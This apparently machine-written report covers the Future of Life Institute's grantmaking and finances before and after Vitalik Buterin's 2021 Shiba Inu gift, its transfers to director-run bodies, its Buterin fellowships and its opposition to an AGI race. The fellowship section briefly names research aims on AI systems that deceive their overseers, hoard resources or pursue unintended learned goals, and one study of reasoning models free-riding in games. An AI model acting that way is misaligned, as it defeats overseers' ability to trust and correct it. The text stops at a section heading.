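# The Future of Life Institute's grantmaking after Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift, and its opposition to an AGI race

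## The Future of Life Institute before 2021

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). It makes grants, publishes open letters, runs educational projects and advocates for policy at the United Nations, in Washington and in the European Union. Until 2021 it was small and relied largely on volunteers. That year Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it tokens worth about $665.8 million on paper, and FLI became a major funder. It is also a prominent opponent of any race to build increasingly powerful AI. This section describes what FLI funded and what it said about races before the gift, which makes it easier to judge how far its opposition to a race determined its later grants.

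Five people founded FLI in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry: Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, one of the founders of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist. The same five make up the board today, with Tegmark as chair, Aguirre as president and chief executive, Chita-Tegmark as secretary, and Tallinn and Krakovna as ordinary members, according to FLI's *Our people* page. They oversaw a few million dollars of research grants in the 2010s and later had hundreds of millions to place.

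Three terms recur in FLI's work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, unlike a program that plays Go superbly but can do nothing else. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover.

### Musk's money and the 2015 round

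In January 2015 FLI held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico and issued an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, as did DeepMind's founders. Elon Musk then pledged $10 million for such research, and FLI issued a request for proposals (RFP), an open call for researchers to compete for grants on a subject the funder chooses. In March, FLI's *AI grant results* (2015) reported about 300 applications, requesting about $100 million in total. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to write full proposals.

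That summer FLI picked 37 teams and planned to pay them about $7 million over up to three years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The archive page for the round, the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had recently made AI risk a priority, added $1,186,000 to Musk's donation because its staff thought that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Musk had capped his share of this first round at $6 million and required FLI to pay it out evenly, $2 million a year for three years. Since many applicants wanted only one or two years of support, FLI could hardly have spent the whole sum without a second donor. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was one of the advisers who read the first applications for Open Philanthropy.

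Most of the money went to academic research on making AI systems behave as intended. Thomas Dietterich, at Oregon State University, proposed algorithms that detect situations their designers had not foreseen, then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Owain Evans, at Oxford, wanted AI systems to learn what people prefer by observing their choices. Existing methods assumed that people plan perfectly, but people procrastinate, so his project tried to infer preferences from flawed behaviour. Paul Christiano proposed a system that acts as its human operator would have acted if involved, which might keep some of the safety of human control while taking less time. A smaller part of the round funded work on society and policy, including legal liability for the acts of autonomous machines, the economics of automation, and human control over AI-driven weapons. This included one large grant of $1.5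 million for a strategic research centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford.

None of the projects that FLI singled out in its announcement aimed to slow the building of AI. FLI was funding work on how to direct it, which Tallinn compared in the same announcement to steering a rocket. He said that acceleration is the first challenge, and that steering matters once the rocket picks up speed.

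Open Philanthropy, FLI's main institutional backer in 2015, was pleased with the outcome but had reservations about the process. It found significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI's estimate had implied. FLI had told finalists that bids under $100,000 stood a better chance, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this helped to drive off some leading institutions and left deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, under-represented among the winners. It also considered an all-volunteer organisation "somewhat risky". Finally, it saw some risk that AI safety work would lead to "counterproductive regulation", though it expected the grants to lower that risk on balance.

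The field was also very small. Open Philanthropy's staff disclosed friendships, former jobs and a shared house that linked them to applicants and to one of the people running the call for proposals, according to GiveWell's copy of the write-up, *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

### What FLI said about races in 2017

FLI opposed races in AI development years before Buterin's 2021 gift. At a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, it coordinated the drafting of the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that 5,720 people have since signed. Three concern competition. Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Principle 18 concerns weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Under principle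 23, people should develop superintelligence only "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization".

Principle 5 addresses a familiar incentive problem. The first team to a breakthrough gets most of the money, prestige and market power. Testing a system properly takes time, so a team that tests risks losing to one that does not. Every team therefore has a reason to skimp on testing, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. Conn (2017) described this problem in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, an article in FLI's series on the principles, and quoted Musk's warning that if a company does not race, its competitors "will crush you". In the same article, the psychologist Joshua Greene described corner-cutting as raising the odds of harm to everyone in order to raise the odds of a private gain. Conn also noted that Chinese companies were trying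 to catch up with American and European ones, while the Partnership on AI, an industry body for cooperation, had mainly Western members.

Several of the experts whom FLI interviewed doubted that the principles could do much. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought race avoidance would be hard to police except by people simply accepting it. *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) reports a sharper objection from Dan Weld, of the University of Washington, who complained that the principle on weapons had no "operational form". A race needs at least two parties, and each can insist that it is only responding to the other, so nobody is ever clearly in breach. The objection applies equally to principle 5, because neither principle includes a test for when someone is racing, a way to check, or a penalty. Others in the article looked to treaties. Bart Selman, of Cornell, wanted talks like those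 once held on atomic and biological weapons, but noted that whether a race should be avoided is a separate question from whether it can be.

The principles are also much milder than FLI's current position, which is that companies and states, including the US and China, should not compete to build AGI or superintelligence first. Principle 5 assumes that teams will keep building AI and calls for them to cooperate on safety. Principle 23 sets a broad condition on developing superintelligence but does not forbid it. Principle 22 comes closest to a limit, since it would put AI systems that improve or copy themselves under "strict safety and control measures". None of the principles calls for laboratories to stop training any system, whereas FLI's 2023 pause letter did.

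### The 2018 round

By 2017 the first grants were nearing their end. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when much of the academic money would end at once, though it noted that FLI had just announced a second round. That round also drew on Musk's pledge. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams requested $47 million, and FLI awarded $2 million to ten projects. About one applicant in eighteen won a grant, compared with one in eight three years earlier. After subtracting Open Philanthropy's share of the first round, the two rounds leave between $2 million and $3 million of Musk's $10 million unaccounted for. Conferences and running costs may explain some of that.

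The call for proposals, the Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*, invited research that served the goals of the Asilomar principles, and two of the ten grants addressed the gap Weld had pointed to. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, listed $224,747 for The Anh Han, at Teesside University in England, to study incentives for keeping safety agreements in an "AI race". Han's method was evolutionary game theory, in which simulated players follow different strategies and the most successful strategies spread. The abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* describes models of a race in which players may follow safety procedures or neglect them. Han would then add rewards and punishments, imposed by other players or by an institution, and see which of them kept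 most players following the procedures. The project aimed to do this "without undue restrictions that would slow down development".

The other grant on competition, $276,000, went to Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, for a programme on the governance of AI. It covered AI research and policy thinking in China, relations between governments and AI firms, the prospects for verifying agreements on the use and development of AI, and the features of AI systems that might guide how states approach them. The work on verification matters most here, since any treaty to limit AI would need a way to check that the parties complied. The programme was meant to study verification, not to argue for a particular limit.

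The remaining eight grants were technical or theoretical. Marcus Hutter, in Australia, received $276,000 for a mathematical theory of how to keep control of a superintelligent agent. Evans won again, receiving $225,000 to test whether people can split hard reasoning into many small, mostly independent pieces. If they can, a person helped by many copies of an AI system might supervise its more capable successor, and the process might be repeated for each later system.

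When FLI announced these grants, Tegmark described a race "between the growing power of AI and the wisdom" with which people manage it. On this view, the remedy for fast progress is more wisdom, which research supplies. A blunter passage, still on FLI's staff page, says the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology". This seems inconsistent with FLI's later campaigns and probably dates from these years.

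FLI's grants, early and late, fall into five groups:

- Technical safety grants pay for research on making AI systems behave as intended.
- Governance grants pay for work on rules, institutions or agreements for AI. Some of this work seeks to limit AI development and some does not, a difference that matters a good deal for FLI's later grants.
- Public engagement grants pay for media, education or organising meant to change what the public or its leaders think about AI.
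- Other-risk grants go to subjects outside AI, such as nuclear war, biotechnology or biodiversity.
- Related-organisation grants are transfers to separate legal bodies that share directors or officers with FLI, or to other bodies that an FLI director runs.

Sorted this way, the 2018 round comes to about $1.5 million for technical safety and $0.5 million for governance, with nothing in the other three groups. Neither governance grant sought to limit AI development.

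### A small organisation in 2020

FLI was still small just before Buterin's gift, according to the tax filings summarised on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page. Its revenue in 2020 was about a fifth of the previous year's, though its net assets, at about $2.4 million, were slightly above their previous peak.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $201,329 | $22,410 | $178,919 |
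| 2015 | $2,107,287 | $1,704,686 | $581,519 |
| 2016 | $3,291,262 | $2,713,185 | $1,159,596 |
| 2017 | $2,305,931 | $1,952,106 | $1,513,421 |
| 2018 | $2,720,278 | $2,991,793 | $1,241,906 |
| 2019 | $2,383,219 | $1,278,585 | $2,346,541 |
| 2020 | $482,479 | $468,809 | $2,360,211 |

FLI spent between $1.3 million and $3 million a year from 2015 to 2019, then under half a million dollars in 2020. The lower figure is usually used to describe FLI before Buterin's gift, which is misleading for the earlier years. Spending fell because the earlier grants had mostly ended and, going by the dates in the Future of Life Institute's *Archives*, FLI opened no new grant programme between June 2018 and April 2021. Its filings record no salaries or officer pay in any year up to 2020. Over the seven years to 2020, FLI took in about $13.5 million, roughly a fiftieth of the paper value of Buterin's 2021 gift.

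By then others were paying for most AI safety work. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites estimates of about $40 million in total funding for 2019, counting donors in the effective altruism movement, and between $10 million and $50 million for 2020. It ranks Open Philanthropy as the largest funder and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Tallinn, as the second largest. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, has worked mainly with the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. After contributing to the 2015 round, it made five grants of between $100,000 and $250,000 each for FLI's general costs, the last of which was $176,000 in 2020. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $510,000 for FLI in its two rounds of 2020, more than FLI spent that year. Of that amount, $377,000 was to come from Tallinn, who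 sat on FLI's board.

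## How the Shiba Inu gift became an endowment

FLI held about $2.4 million at the end of 2020. Within five months, Buterin had given it part of a fortune in Shiba Inu (SHIB), a cryptocurrency that imitates Dogecoin, which began as a joke about Bitcoin. SHIB's anonymous makers launched it in 2020 and sent about half of all tokens to Buterin's wallet without asking him. Anyone who knows a wallet's address can send tokens to it, and promoters of new coins often send some to famous people in the hope that buyers will take this for an endorsement. The transfer also kept about half the supply off the market for as long as Buterin left it alone.

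In the spring of 2021 the price of SHIB soared, making Buterin's tokens worth billions of dollars on paper. That May he destroyed most of them by sending them to an address from which nobody can spend them. He split the rest between a Covid relief fund in India and FLI.

### What the tokens were worth

FLI's 2021 tax return lists $665,882,523 in non-cash gifts, according to Intellispect, a website that reproduces data from American nonprofits' returns. Nearly all of this was presumably SHIB. A charity records a gift at its fair value when it arrives. For a token, this booked value is usually the number of tokens multiplied by the market price. The realised value, which is the money the charity gets by selling, can be much lower, because the market price reflects only the latest trades, which may be small.

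The gap is easiest to see on a decentralised exchange, a common place to trade new tokens. Sellers there trade with a pool of two assets, such as SHIB and a token pegged to the dollar. In the simplest design, each trade must keep the product of the two amounts constant. If the pool holds R SHIB and D dollars, a tiny sale brings in D/R dollars per token, and a sale of q tokens brings in D × q/(R + q) dollars, which is less than D however large q is.

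Suppose the pool contains $25 million, and someone owns tokens worth $600 million at the current price. That person has 24 times as many tokens as the pool. Selling them all at once would bring in $24 million, or 4% of their paper value, and lower the price by more than 99%.

Buterin made a similar guess about FLI's tokens, expecting FLI to cash out between $10 million and $25 million, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026). He thought the market for SHIB was too shallow to absorb more, as The Block's *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group that cashed out* explains. FLI raised about $500 million, or 20 to 50 times as much. The example above assumes a single sale and no new buyers. Selling gradually gives buyers time to arrive, and in 2021 a great many people wanted SHIB. The $1 billion in MEXC's title may be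 a rough paper value for a larger block of tokens, as it matches neither the booked nor the realised value of FLI's share.

So Buterin thought he was giving an ordinary amount for a large donor, which is part of the background to his later criticism of FLI.

### From $665.9 million to $11.6 million

The table shows FLI's net assets over the two years after the gift, in millions of dollars. The 2021 figures come from FLI's tax return, which Intellispect and ProPublica reproduce. The 2022 figures come from FLI's *Statements of Financial Position*, a short set of accounts in the German parliament's lobbying register.

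| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Net assets at start of year | 2.4 | 537.1 |
| Contributions | +670.5 | +0.02 |
| Interest and dividends | +2.6 | +4.4 |
| Losses on sales (2021) or on all investments (2022) | −123.6 | −150.8 |
| Grants | −13.5 | −372.7 |
| Other spending | −2.5 | −6.3 |
| Other changes | +1.2 | – |
| Net assets at end of year | 537.1 | 11.6 |

Only about $4.6 million of the 2021 contributions came in cash. The $1.2 million under "other changes" is the amount needed to reconcile the year's figures. It is probably a rise in the value of assets that FLI had not sold. The tax form does not count such gains as revenue.

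These figures allow a rough check of Buterin's $500 million. If FLI sold all its tokens in 2021 and its entire loss on sales came from them, it raised about $542 million ($665.9 million less $123.6 million). But it may have kept some tokens. Its assets at the end of that year included $78.0 million in cash and savings, $335.0 million in securities and $123.9 million in "other assets", a catch-all line that could include unsold cryptocurrency. A year later FLI had only $28,400 in digital assets, and its 2022 return records another $90.0 million in losses on sales. If those losses also came entirely from tokens, FLI raised about $452 million in total. Buterin's figure lies between these two totals, and the accounts don't contain enough detail for a more exact estimate.

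The $90.0 million also accounts for part of FLI's $150.8 million investment loss in 2022. The other $60.8 million was a fall in the value of assets that FLI did not sell. Since FLI had only $11.4 million of investments left in December, most of that fall was probably in assets it gave away during the year. Shares and cryptocurrencies both lost value in 2022.

Over the two years, FLI lost about $274 million on sales and investments, equal to 41% of the booked value of its non-cash gifts in 2021. It is therefore misleading to say that FLI had $665.9 million to spend. It had perhaps $540 million at the end of 2021, and less than $400 million when it divided up the money in 2022.

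### Where the 2022 grants went

Just over half of the $372.7 million that FLI recorded as grants in 2022 went to two new organisations that FLI's own directors ran, so the directors still controlled that money, which is unusual for a grant.

The larger transfer, $162,587,667, set up the Lightcone Foundation, a Nevada charity with no employees. Its 2022 tax return is available through Siviq, which republishes nonprofit filings. Tegmark was Lightcone's president, Aguirre its secretary, Chita-Tegmark its treasurer and Tallinn its fourth director. FLI transferred $112.6 million in publicly traded securities and the rest, presumably, in cash. By the end of the year, Lightcone had paid out $10 million and lost $5.6 million on its investments, and it had $147.7 million left. This included $129.5 million in traded securities, $11.6 million in stakes in private companies, $6.5 million in hedge funds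 and $100 in cash.

This is a different body from Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong. According to Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, it received two general support grants totalling $4.5 million. People often confuse the two bodies because of the shared name, especially as both work on risks to humanity's long-term future.

FLI gave $25,025,000 to the second new organisation, the Future of Life Foundation. Aguirre was its president and Chita-Tegmark its treasurer. Cause IQ, a nonprofit database, lists the same amount for the foundation's contributions in 2022, so FLI was its only donor that year.

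Some databases put these transfers in the wrong year. Kindora, a search tool for people seeking grants, dates both to 2025, but both recipients reported the money in their own returns for the year that ended in December 2022. Kindora also puts FLI's "annual giving" at $207.1 million, which is the sum of grants from several years. The wrong date is a serious error for anyone studying FLI's recent priorities, because it makes a one-off reorganisation look like the biggest grant of 2025.

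These two transfers leave $185.1 million of the 2022 total. About $4 million of that is probably two grants described below, one to the Improve the News Foundation and one to a biodiversity project. The other recipients should be in Schedule I of FLI's return, where a charity lists the American organisations it funds, but Kindora's list of FLI's grants omits them. The recipients of about $181 million, more than Lightcone received, are therefore not identified here.

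Much of it may have gone into a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity. The donor permanently gives up ownership of the money to the charity but can continue to recommend where it should go, and the charity usually follows the advice. In 2021, FLI gave $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity in California, for "charitable work in support of FLI's mission". Lightcone gave the foundation the same amount in 2022, for a purpose described in almost identical words, and stated in its return that the money went into a donor-advised fund whose spending it "closely advises and monitors".

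Money in such a fund is hard to trace because the host charity lists the grants from all its accounts together, without showing who recommended each one. A funder can announce grants that never appear in its own accounts, which show only a single grant to the fund in an earlier year. There are signs that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made grants this way. FLI's *2022 Annual Report* gives an "amount recommended" for each grant it describes, the usual term for grants from donor-advised funds. One of these was $1 million for the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that promotes new technologies, but Kindora lists only a later and smaller grant from FLI to Foresight. The yearly totals in FLI's accounts may therefore not match the grants it announced.

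### Why the annual report shows $4.4 million

The same annual report gives total expenditure for 2022 as $4.4 million, about 1% of the $379.0 million in the accounts. Most of the difference arises because the report's table covers "expenditures for FLI activities" and has no line for grants paid out. Its lines are for personnel (including the cost of reviewing grants), media, prizes, legal services, administration and events.

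Even excluding grants, FLI spent $6.3 million in 2022, $1.9 million more than the report shows, and FLI does not explain the difference. The report also lists income for the year as "about 10,000 USD", while the accounts show $21,898 in donations and almost $4.4 million in interest and dividends.

The report says that Buterin's gift "in part serves as an endowment" and that FLI had covered its costs from it. It describes five grants, worth $3.7 million in total, as a selection of those made that year. These statements are strictly true, and the tax returns are public, but the report does not mention the Lightcone Foundation or the Future of Life Foundation, to which FLI had moved $187.6 million. That was by far the largest financial decision FLI made in 2022. FLI has since changed its practice, and the 2025 spending table on its *Finances* page includes grants and agrees with the audited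 accounts.

### Spending from 2023 to 2025

After the transfers, FLI had $11.6 million of its own. It spent $16.3 million in 2023, funded mostly by selling investments, and ended that year with $1.2 million. Since then it has depended on related organisations. The figures below come from FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 and its *Financial Statements* for 2025.

| Year | Total spending | Grants | Marketing and communications | Payroll | Contributions received |
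|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $16,317,712 | $9,199,231 | $960,938 | $2,588,551 | $4,874,714 |
| 2024 | $17,399,051 | $7,262,618 | $1,861,938 | $3,563,277 | $21,136,620 |
| 2025 | $46,191,762 | $26,723,738 | $5,794,889 | $5,018,628 | $45,234,659 |

FLI's financial year is the calendar year. The earlier, shorter accounts list $9.86 million in grants for 2023. That figure evidently includes $657,760 of "contracts and awards", which the audited version lists separately.

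FLI's spending barely rose in 2024, then more than doubled in 2025. Grants almost quadrupled that year, and spending on marketing and communications tripled, to six times its 2023 level. FLI now spends more on marketing and communications than on its staff.

Even the 2023 figure for grants appears to overstate what FLI gave to others. Kindora lists a further transfer of $6,511,558 from FLI to the Lightcone Foundation, again under 2025. The first transfer accounts for all the contributions in Lightcone's 2022 return, and the further transfer is missing from the grants in FLI's 2024 return, as republished by Siviq, so it was probably made in 2023. If so, 71% of FLI's 2023 grants went back into its own reserves, and about $2.7 million went to other bodies. Grants to other bodies would then have risen about tenfold between 2023 and 2025, far more than the table suggests.

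FLI also supported some outside work through payments other than grants. In 2024 it paid Mithril Security, a French company, $1,452,708 for research and development on the security of computing hardware. Only two grants on its tax return for that year were larger: $2,470,096 to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, for several sponsored projects, and $1.5 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence. FLI also paid $1,124,927 to Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, and $439,130 to the law firm Dentons for advice on strategy and lobbying.

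### Lightcone as the endowment

Small donors now contribute almost nothing to FLI's budget, although FLI states that it has received more than 1,800 donations since its founding. In 2024 related organisations gave it $21,050,000, all of it in investments, while all other donors gave $86,620. In 2025 Lightcone gave $45,197,838 and everyone else gave $36,821, less than a thousandth of the total.

FLI itself had only $4.3 million in net assets at the end of 2025, enough for about five weeks of spending at that year's rate. The endowment is therefore Lightcone's portfolio, perhaps along with money in donor-advised funds, and FLI draws on it as needed.

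The gift is an endowment only in a loose sense. In accounting, an endowment is money that a donor requires a charity to keep and invest, or that the charity's board has formally set aside for the long term. FLI reported having neither kind in its 2024 return, as did Lightcone in 2022. FLI's finances page uses the more careful phrase "funds functioning as an endowment". The published accounts show nothing that would prevent the directors from spending the money quickly.

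They seem to be doing so. Lightcone last reported its assets in December 2022, when it held $147.7 million. Adding the $6.5 million that FLI probably sent in 2023, and subtracting Lightcone's payments of $21.05 million in 2024 and $45.2 million in 2025, leaves $88.0 million. FLI also received $4.25 million in investments in 2023. If this came from Lightcone too, the balance falls to about $83.7 million. Either balance would last less than two more years at the 2025 rate.

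This calculation ignores investment returns and any grants Lightcone made to others. With a return of 10% a year, Lightcone would have had about $131 million at the end of 2025, enough for nearly three years. The missing $181 million matters more, because it would pay for another four years if FLI's directors can still direct it through a donor-advised fund. Either way, spending at the 2025 level looks more like that of a campaign with a deadline than that of a permanent institution, which would commonly spend around 4% or 5% of its assets a year. Spending this quickly would make sense for people who expect AGI soon, but that explanation is an inference from the numbers, and FLI may cut its spending again.

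Under American law, a charity that gets most of its money from one source would often count as a private foundation rather than a public charity. Private foundations have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, pay tax on their investment income and can hardly lobby at all. FLI and Lightcone avoid this by registering as "supporting organizations", charities that exist to help another charity with its work. The charity they support is the Future of Life Foundation, which FLI created in 2022. On its 2024 return, FLI counted all $17.4 million it spent that year as support for the foundation, on the grounds that the two have the same mission.

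FLI does not give its reasons for this arrangement in the return, but one clear benefit is that it can spend up to $1 million a year on lobbying. It reported spending $89,004 on lobbying in 2021, $293,683 in 2022, $377,752 in 2023 and $401,201 in 2024. These sums are small compared with its communications budget, though the legal definition of lobbying leaves out much of what most people would call advocacy.

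### Grants to bodies that FLI's directors run

FLI has also funded its directors' projects outside this structure. The main one is the Improve the News Foundation, founded by Tegmark, which runs a news site comparing how different outlets cover the same events. FLI gave it $3.25 million in 2021 for "improved truth-finding tools". Apart from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which got $10 million, the only other organisation listed as a recipient in FLI's return for that year was The Future Society, a policy group that got $120,000.

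FLI then made two more grants to Improve the News, of $2.95 million and $2.1 million. Kindora dates both to 2025, but FLI's 2024 return lists neither, and Kindora's data appear to end with that return. The larger grant and the transfer to Lightcone would together slightly exceed FLI's total grants for 2023, so FLI probably made the larger grant in 2022 and the smaller one in 2023.

| Recipient | Probable year | Amount |
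|---|---|---|
| Improve the News Foundation | 2021 | $3,250,000 |
| Lightcone Foundation | 2022 | $162,587,667 |
| Future of Life Foundation | 2022 | $25,025,000 |
| Improve the News Foundation | 2022 | $2,950,000 |
| Wise Ancestors | 2022 | $1,113,685 |
| Lightcone Foundation | 2023 | $6,511,558 |
| Improve the News Foundation | 2023 | $2,100,000 |
| Wise Ancestors | 2024 | $169,000 |

Wise Ancestors is a biodiversity project that sequences species' genomes and stores biological samples. Aguirre was on its board by 2025, though he may not have been when FLI made the first grant.

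Improve the News received $8.3 million in total and Wise Ancestors about $1.3 million. Neither has an obvious connection to a race to build AGI. Both fit FLI's broad mission, which covers all powerful technologies and the future of life in general, but the grants suggest that the directors' personal interests influenced FLI's grantmaking in these years at least as much as any view on AI races did.

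An FLI director runs the Beneficial AI Foundation, another related organisation. FLI paid salaries and other costs for the foundation under a cost-sharing agreement, and the foundation owed FLI $163,034 at the end of 2025. The Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,308 under a similar agreement, while FLI owed it $430,343 for consultants. These are debts between organisations that share costs, so they don't count towards FLI's grants. In the related-party note to its 2025 accounts, FLI reports no grants to related organisations that year.

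The group also pays some of its directors. FLI paid no salaries before 2021. In 2022 it paid Tegmark $466,421, Aguirre $391,144 and Chita-Tegmark $91,827. Tegmark has taken no pay from FLI since then, but related organisations paid him $409,755 in 2023 and $457,840 in 2024. In 2025 FLI paid one director $470,826 as an employee and another $333,185 in consulting fees. Its accounts don't name either director. Tallinn and Krakovna received nothing in any year up to 2024.

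### Rules on independence

FLI's finances page lists several rules meant to protect its judgement. FLI takes no donations from "Big Tech" or from companies trying to build AGI, and names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. It also refuses money from any government. This policy is stricter than the one in FLI's early years, when Musk paid for most of its grants, although he gave as an individual and had not yet founded an AI company. The rule on companies covers donations, and FLI does not say on that page whether it also applies to Lightcone's investments, which could include shares in technology companies, as most broad stock funds do.

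FLI says that Buterin's gift was unconditional and that he has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. Its 2021 tax return supports the claim that the gift was unconditional, since FLI reported all of its $537.1 million in net assets as free of donor restrictions. Buterin's lack of a role is harder to check from outside, but he has publicly complained about FLI's direction, which would be odd if he had a say in it.

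FLI says that Tallinn is the only donor, past or present, who influences its positions. He votes as one of its five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. FLI's staff develop the positions, and the board checks that they fit the mission.

Under the conflict-of-interest policy, directors and officers file a disclosure statement each year, which the whole board reviews. A subcommittee of independent directors sets pay, guided by salaries at American nonprofits of similar size. FLI reported that it had found no conflicts of interest in 2024. ProPublica, however, marks the 2022 return as one with "reported conflict of interest transactions", without giving details. The transfers to Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation took place in 2022, and three directors began to draw substantial pay that year.

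The policy applies to a small, close-knit board. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married, and FLI counted only two of its five directors as independent in 2024. The tax form's test for independence is mainly about pay, business dealings and family ties, so the two were presumably Tallinn and Krakovna. At Lightcone, one director in four was independent in 2022. Much the same people are on both sides when Lightcone gives money to FLI.

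Because of the endowment, no company, government or living donor can threaten to cut off FLI's funds, so it is free to take positions that most of the AI industry dislikes. But FLI also has not had to persuade strangers that its work is worth funding since 2021, as a charity that raises money every year must. Its grants therefore reflect the views of its five directors more directly than they would if it relied on many donors.

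## The first grants from the gift, 2021–2022

In 2021 the Future of Life Institute announced a $25 million multi-year grant programme to reduce existential risk. This was less than 4% of the booked value of Buterin's tokens. FLI thanked Buterin in the announcement but did not give the size of his gift. VICE World News later reported that he had donated $25 million, probably confusing the size of the programme with that of the gift.

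The programme had four aims. One was to reduce existential risk directly, for instance by making sure that powerful AI serves humanity's interests. The others were to avoid damaging international cooperation, to strengthen it, and to give people shared goals worth cooperating for. FLI argued that technology "is not a zero-sum game" and that humanity will most likely flourish or fail as a whole. Its examples of threats to cooperation were nuclear war, engineered pandemics, an arms race in autonomous weapons, and the extreme nationalism that biased media can stir up. They did not include a race to build AGI. The concern about biased media helps explain FLI's grant that year to the foundation behind Tegmark's news site.

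The Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned "Shiba Inu Grants" for projects and "Vitalik Buterin Fellowships" for people early in their careers. Applicants could live anywhere, but they normally needed the backing of a research institution or nonprofit, and they could apply only when FLI issued a call. The programme began with fellowships for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, according to the *FLI November 2021 Newsletter*.

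### The Buterin fellowships

The fellowships pay for research on "AI existential safety". The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* defines this as either analysis of how AI would be most likely to cause an existential catastrophe and which research could make that less likely, or technical work that would, if it succeeded, help bring the risk down to "extremely low levels". FLI's examples include predicting how a system will behave in conditions unlike those of its training, and designing goals that give a system no reason to deceive its overseers or hoard resources.

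Under FLI's definition, research on keeping self-driving cars from crashing does not qualify by itself, though FLI calls such work valuable. Research on making AI more capable qualifies only if it is part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. The definition does not obviously cover research on laws, treaties or a pause. FLI later created separate fellowships on AI governance in the US and China.

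A PhD fellow receives tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of up to $40,000 a year in the US, UK or Canada, and $10,000 for research costs such as travel and computing. FLI adjusts the stipend for other countries. People who had already started a PhD could apply only if they would otherwise lack funding for this work. A postdoctoral fellow receives $80,000 a year for three years, subject to yearly progress reports, and up to $10,000 for research. Postdoctoral applicants need a mentor, typically a professor, who commits in writing to support their research, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

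Jones (2022) reported in the *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* that almost 100 people applied in the first year, and that a panel of 25 outside academics chose eight PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher. About one in eleven applicants succeeded, compared with one in eighteen in FLI's 2018 round.

Most of the winners worked on making machine learning systems more reliable. Johannes Treutlein, at Berkeley, studied whether a system keeps pursuing its intended goal when its surroundings change. He also studied "learned optimisation", in which training produces a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may not be the one its makers intended. Usman Anwar, at Cambridge, worked on inferring the rules people follow by observing their behaviour, and on penalties that discourage an AI system from causing large side effects. Xin Cynthia Chen, at ETH Zurich, was interested in settings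 where mistakes have serious consequences and people give the system little feedback. The postdoctoral fellow, Nisan Stiennon, worked at Berkeley on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an idealised agent reasons and makes decisions.

FLI and Open Philanthropy split the cost equally for five of the eight PhD students: Anwar, Chen, Treutlein, Erik Jenner and Zhijing Jin. Kindora lists $161,865 from FLI to Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, for an AI fellowship programme, which was probably part of FLI's share. If every fellow drew the full stipend for the full term, FLI's share of the stipends for the first class would be about $1.3 million, plus tuition and research costs.

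Three of the fellows, Stephen Casper, Chen and Anwar, worked on a 2023 paper about open problems and basic limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. Jin is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Jin's group found in one paper that reasoning models become free-riders in games where players can contribute to a shared good.

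Later classes were much smaller. FLI lists two PhD fellows for each year from 2023 to 2025 and three for 2026, bringing the total to 17. *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* lists four postdoctoral fellows. FLI is reassessing the programme and is not taking applications in autumn 2026, and it has given no date for reopening.

The fellowships now carry a condition based on FLI's opposition to an AGI race. Fellows must confirm that they know FLI considers it "a net negative for humanity" for them to join a company that is racing to build AGI or superintelligence and is not pushing for strong, binding regulation, even if they join a safety team. FLI lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. Fellows who take such a job within two years of finishing the fellowship agree to donate half of their gross pay, including stock options and bonuses, to a charity acceptable to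 both them and FLI.

This condition is demanding because these companies employ many of the world's AI safety researchers. FLI must have written the current wording after it chose the first class, because Musk didn't found xAI until 2023 and the terms Jones described in 2022 include nothing similar. The condition limits where fellows can work afterwards without a large cost to themselves, but it doesn't change what they may study, which is still mainly technical safety.

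### Research on nuclear war

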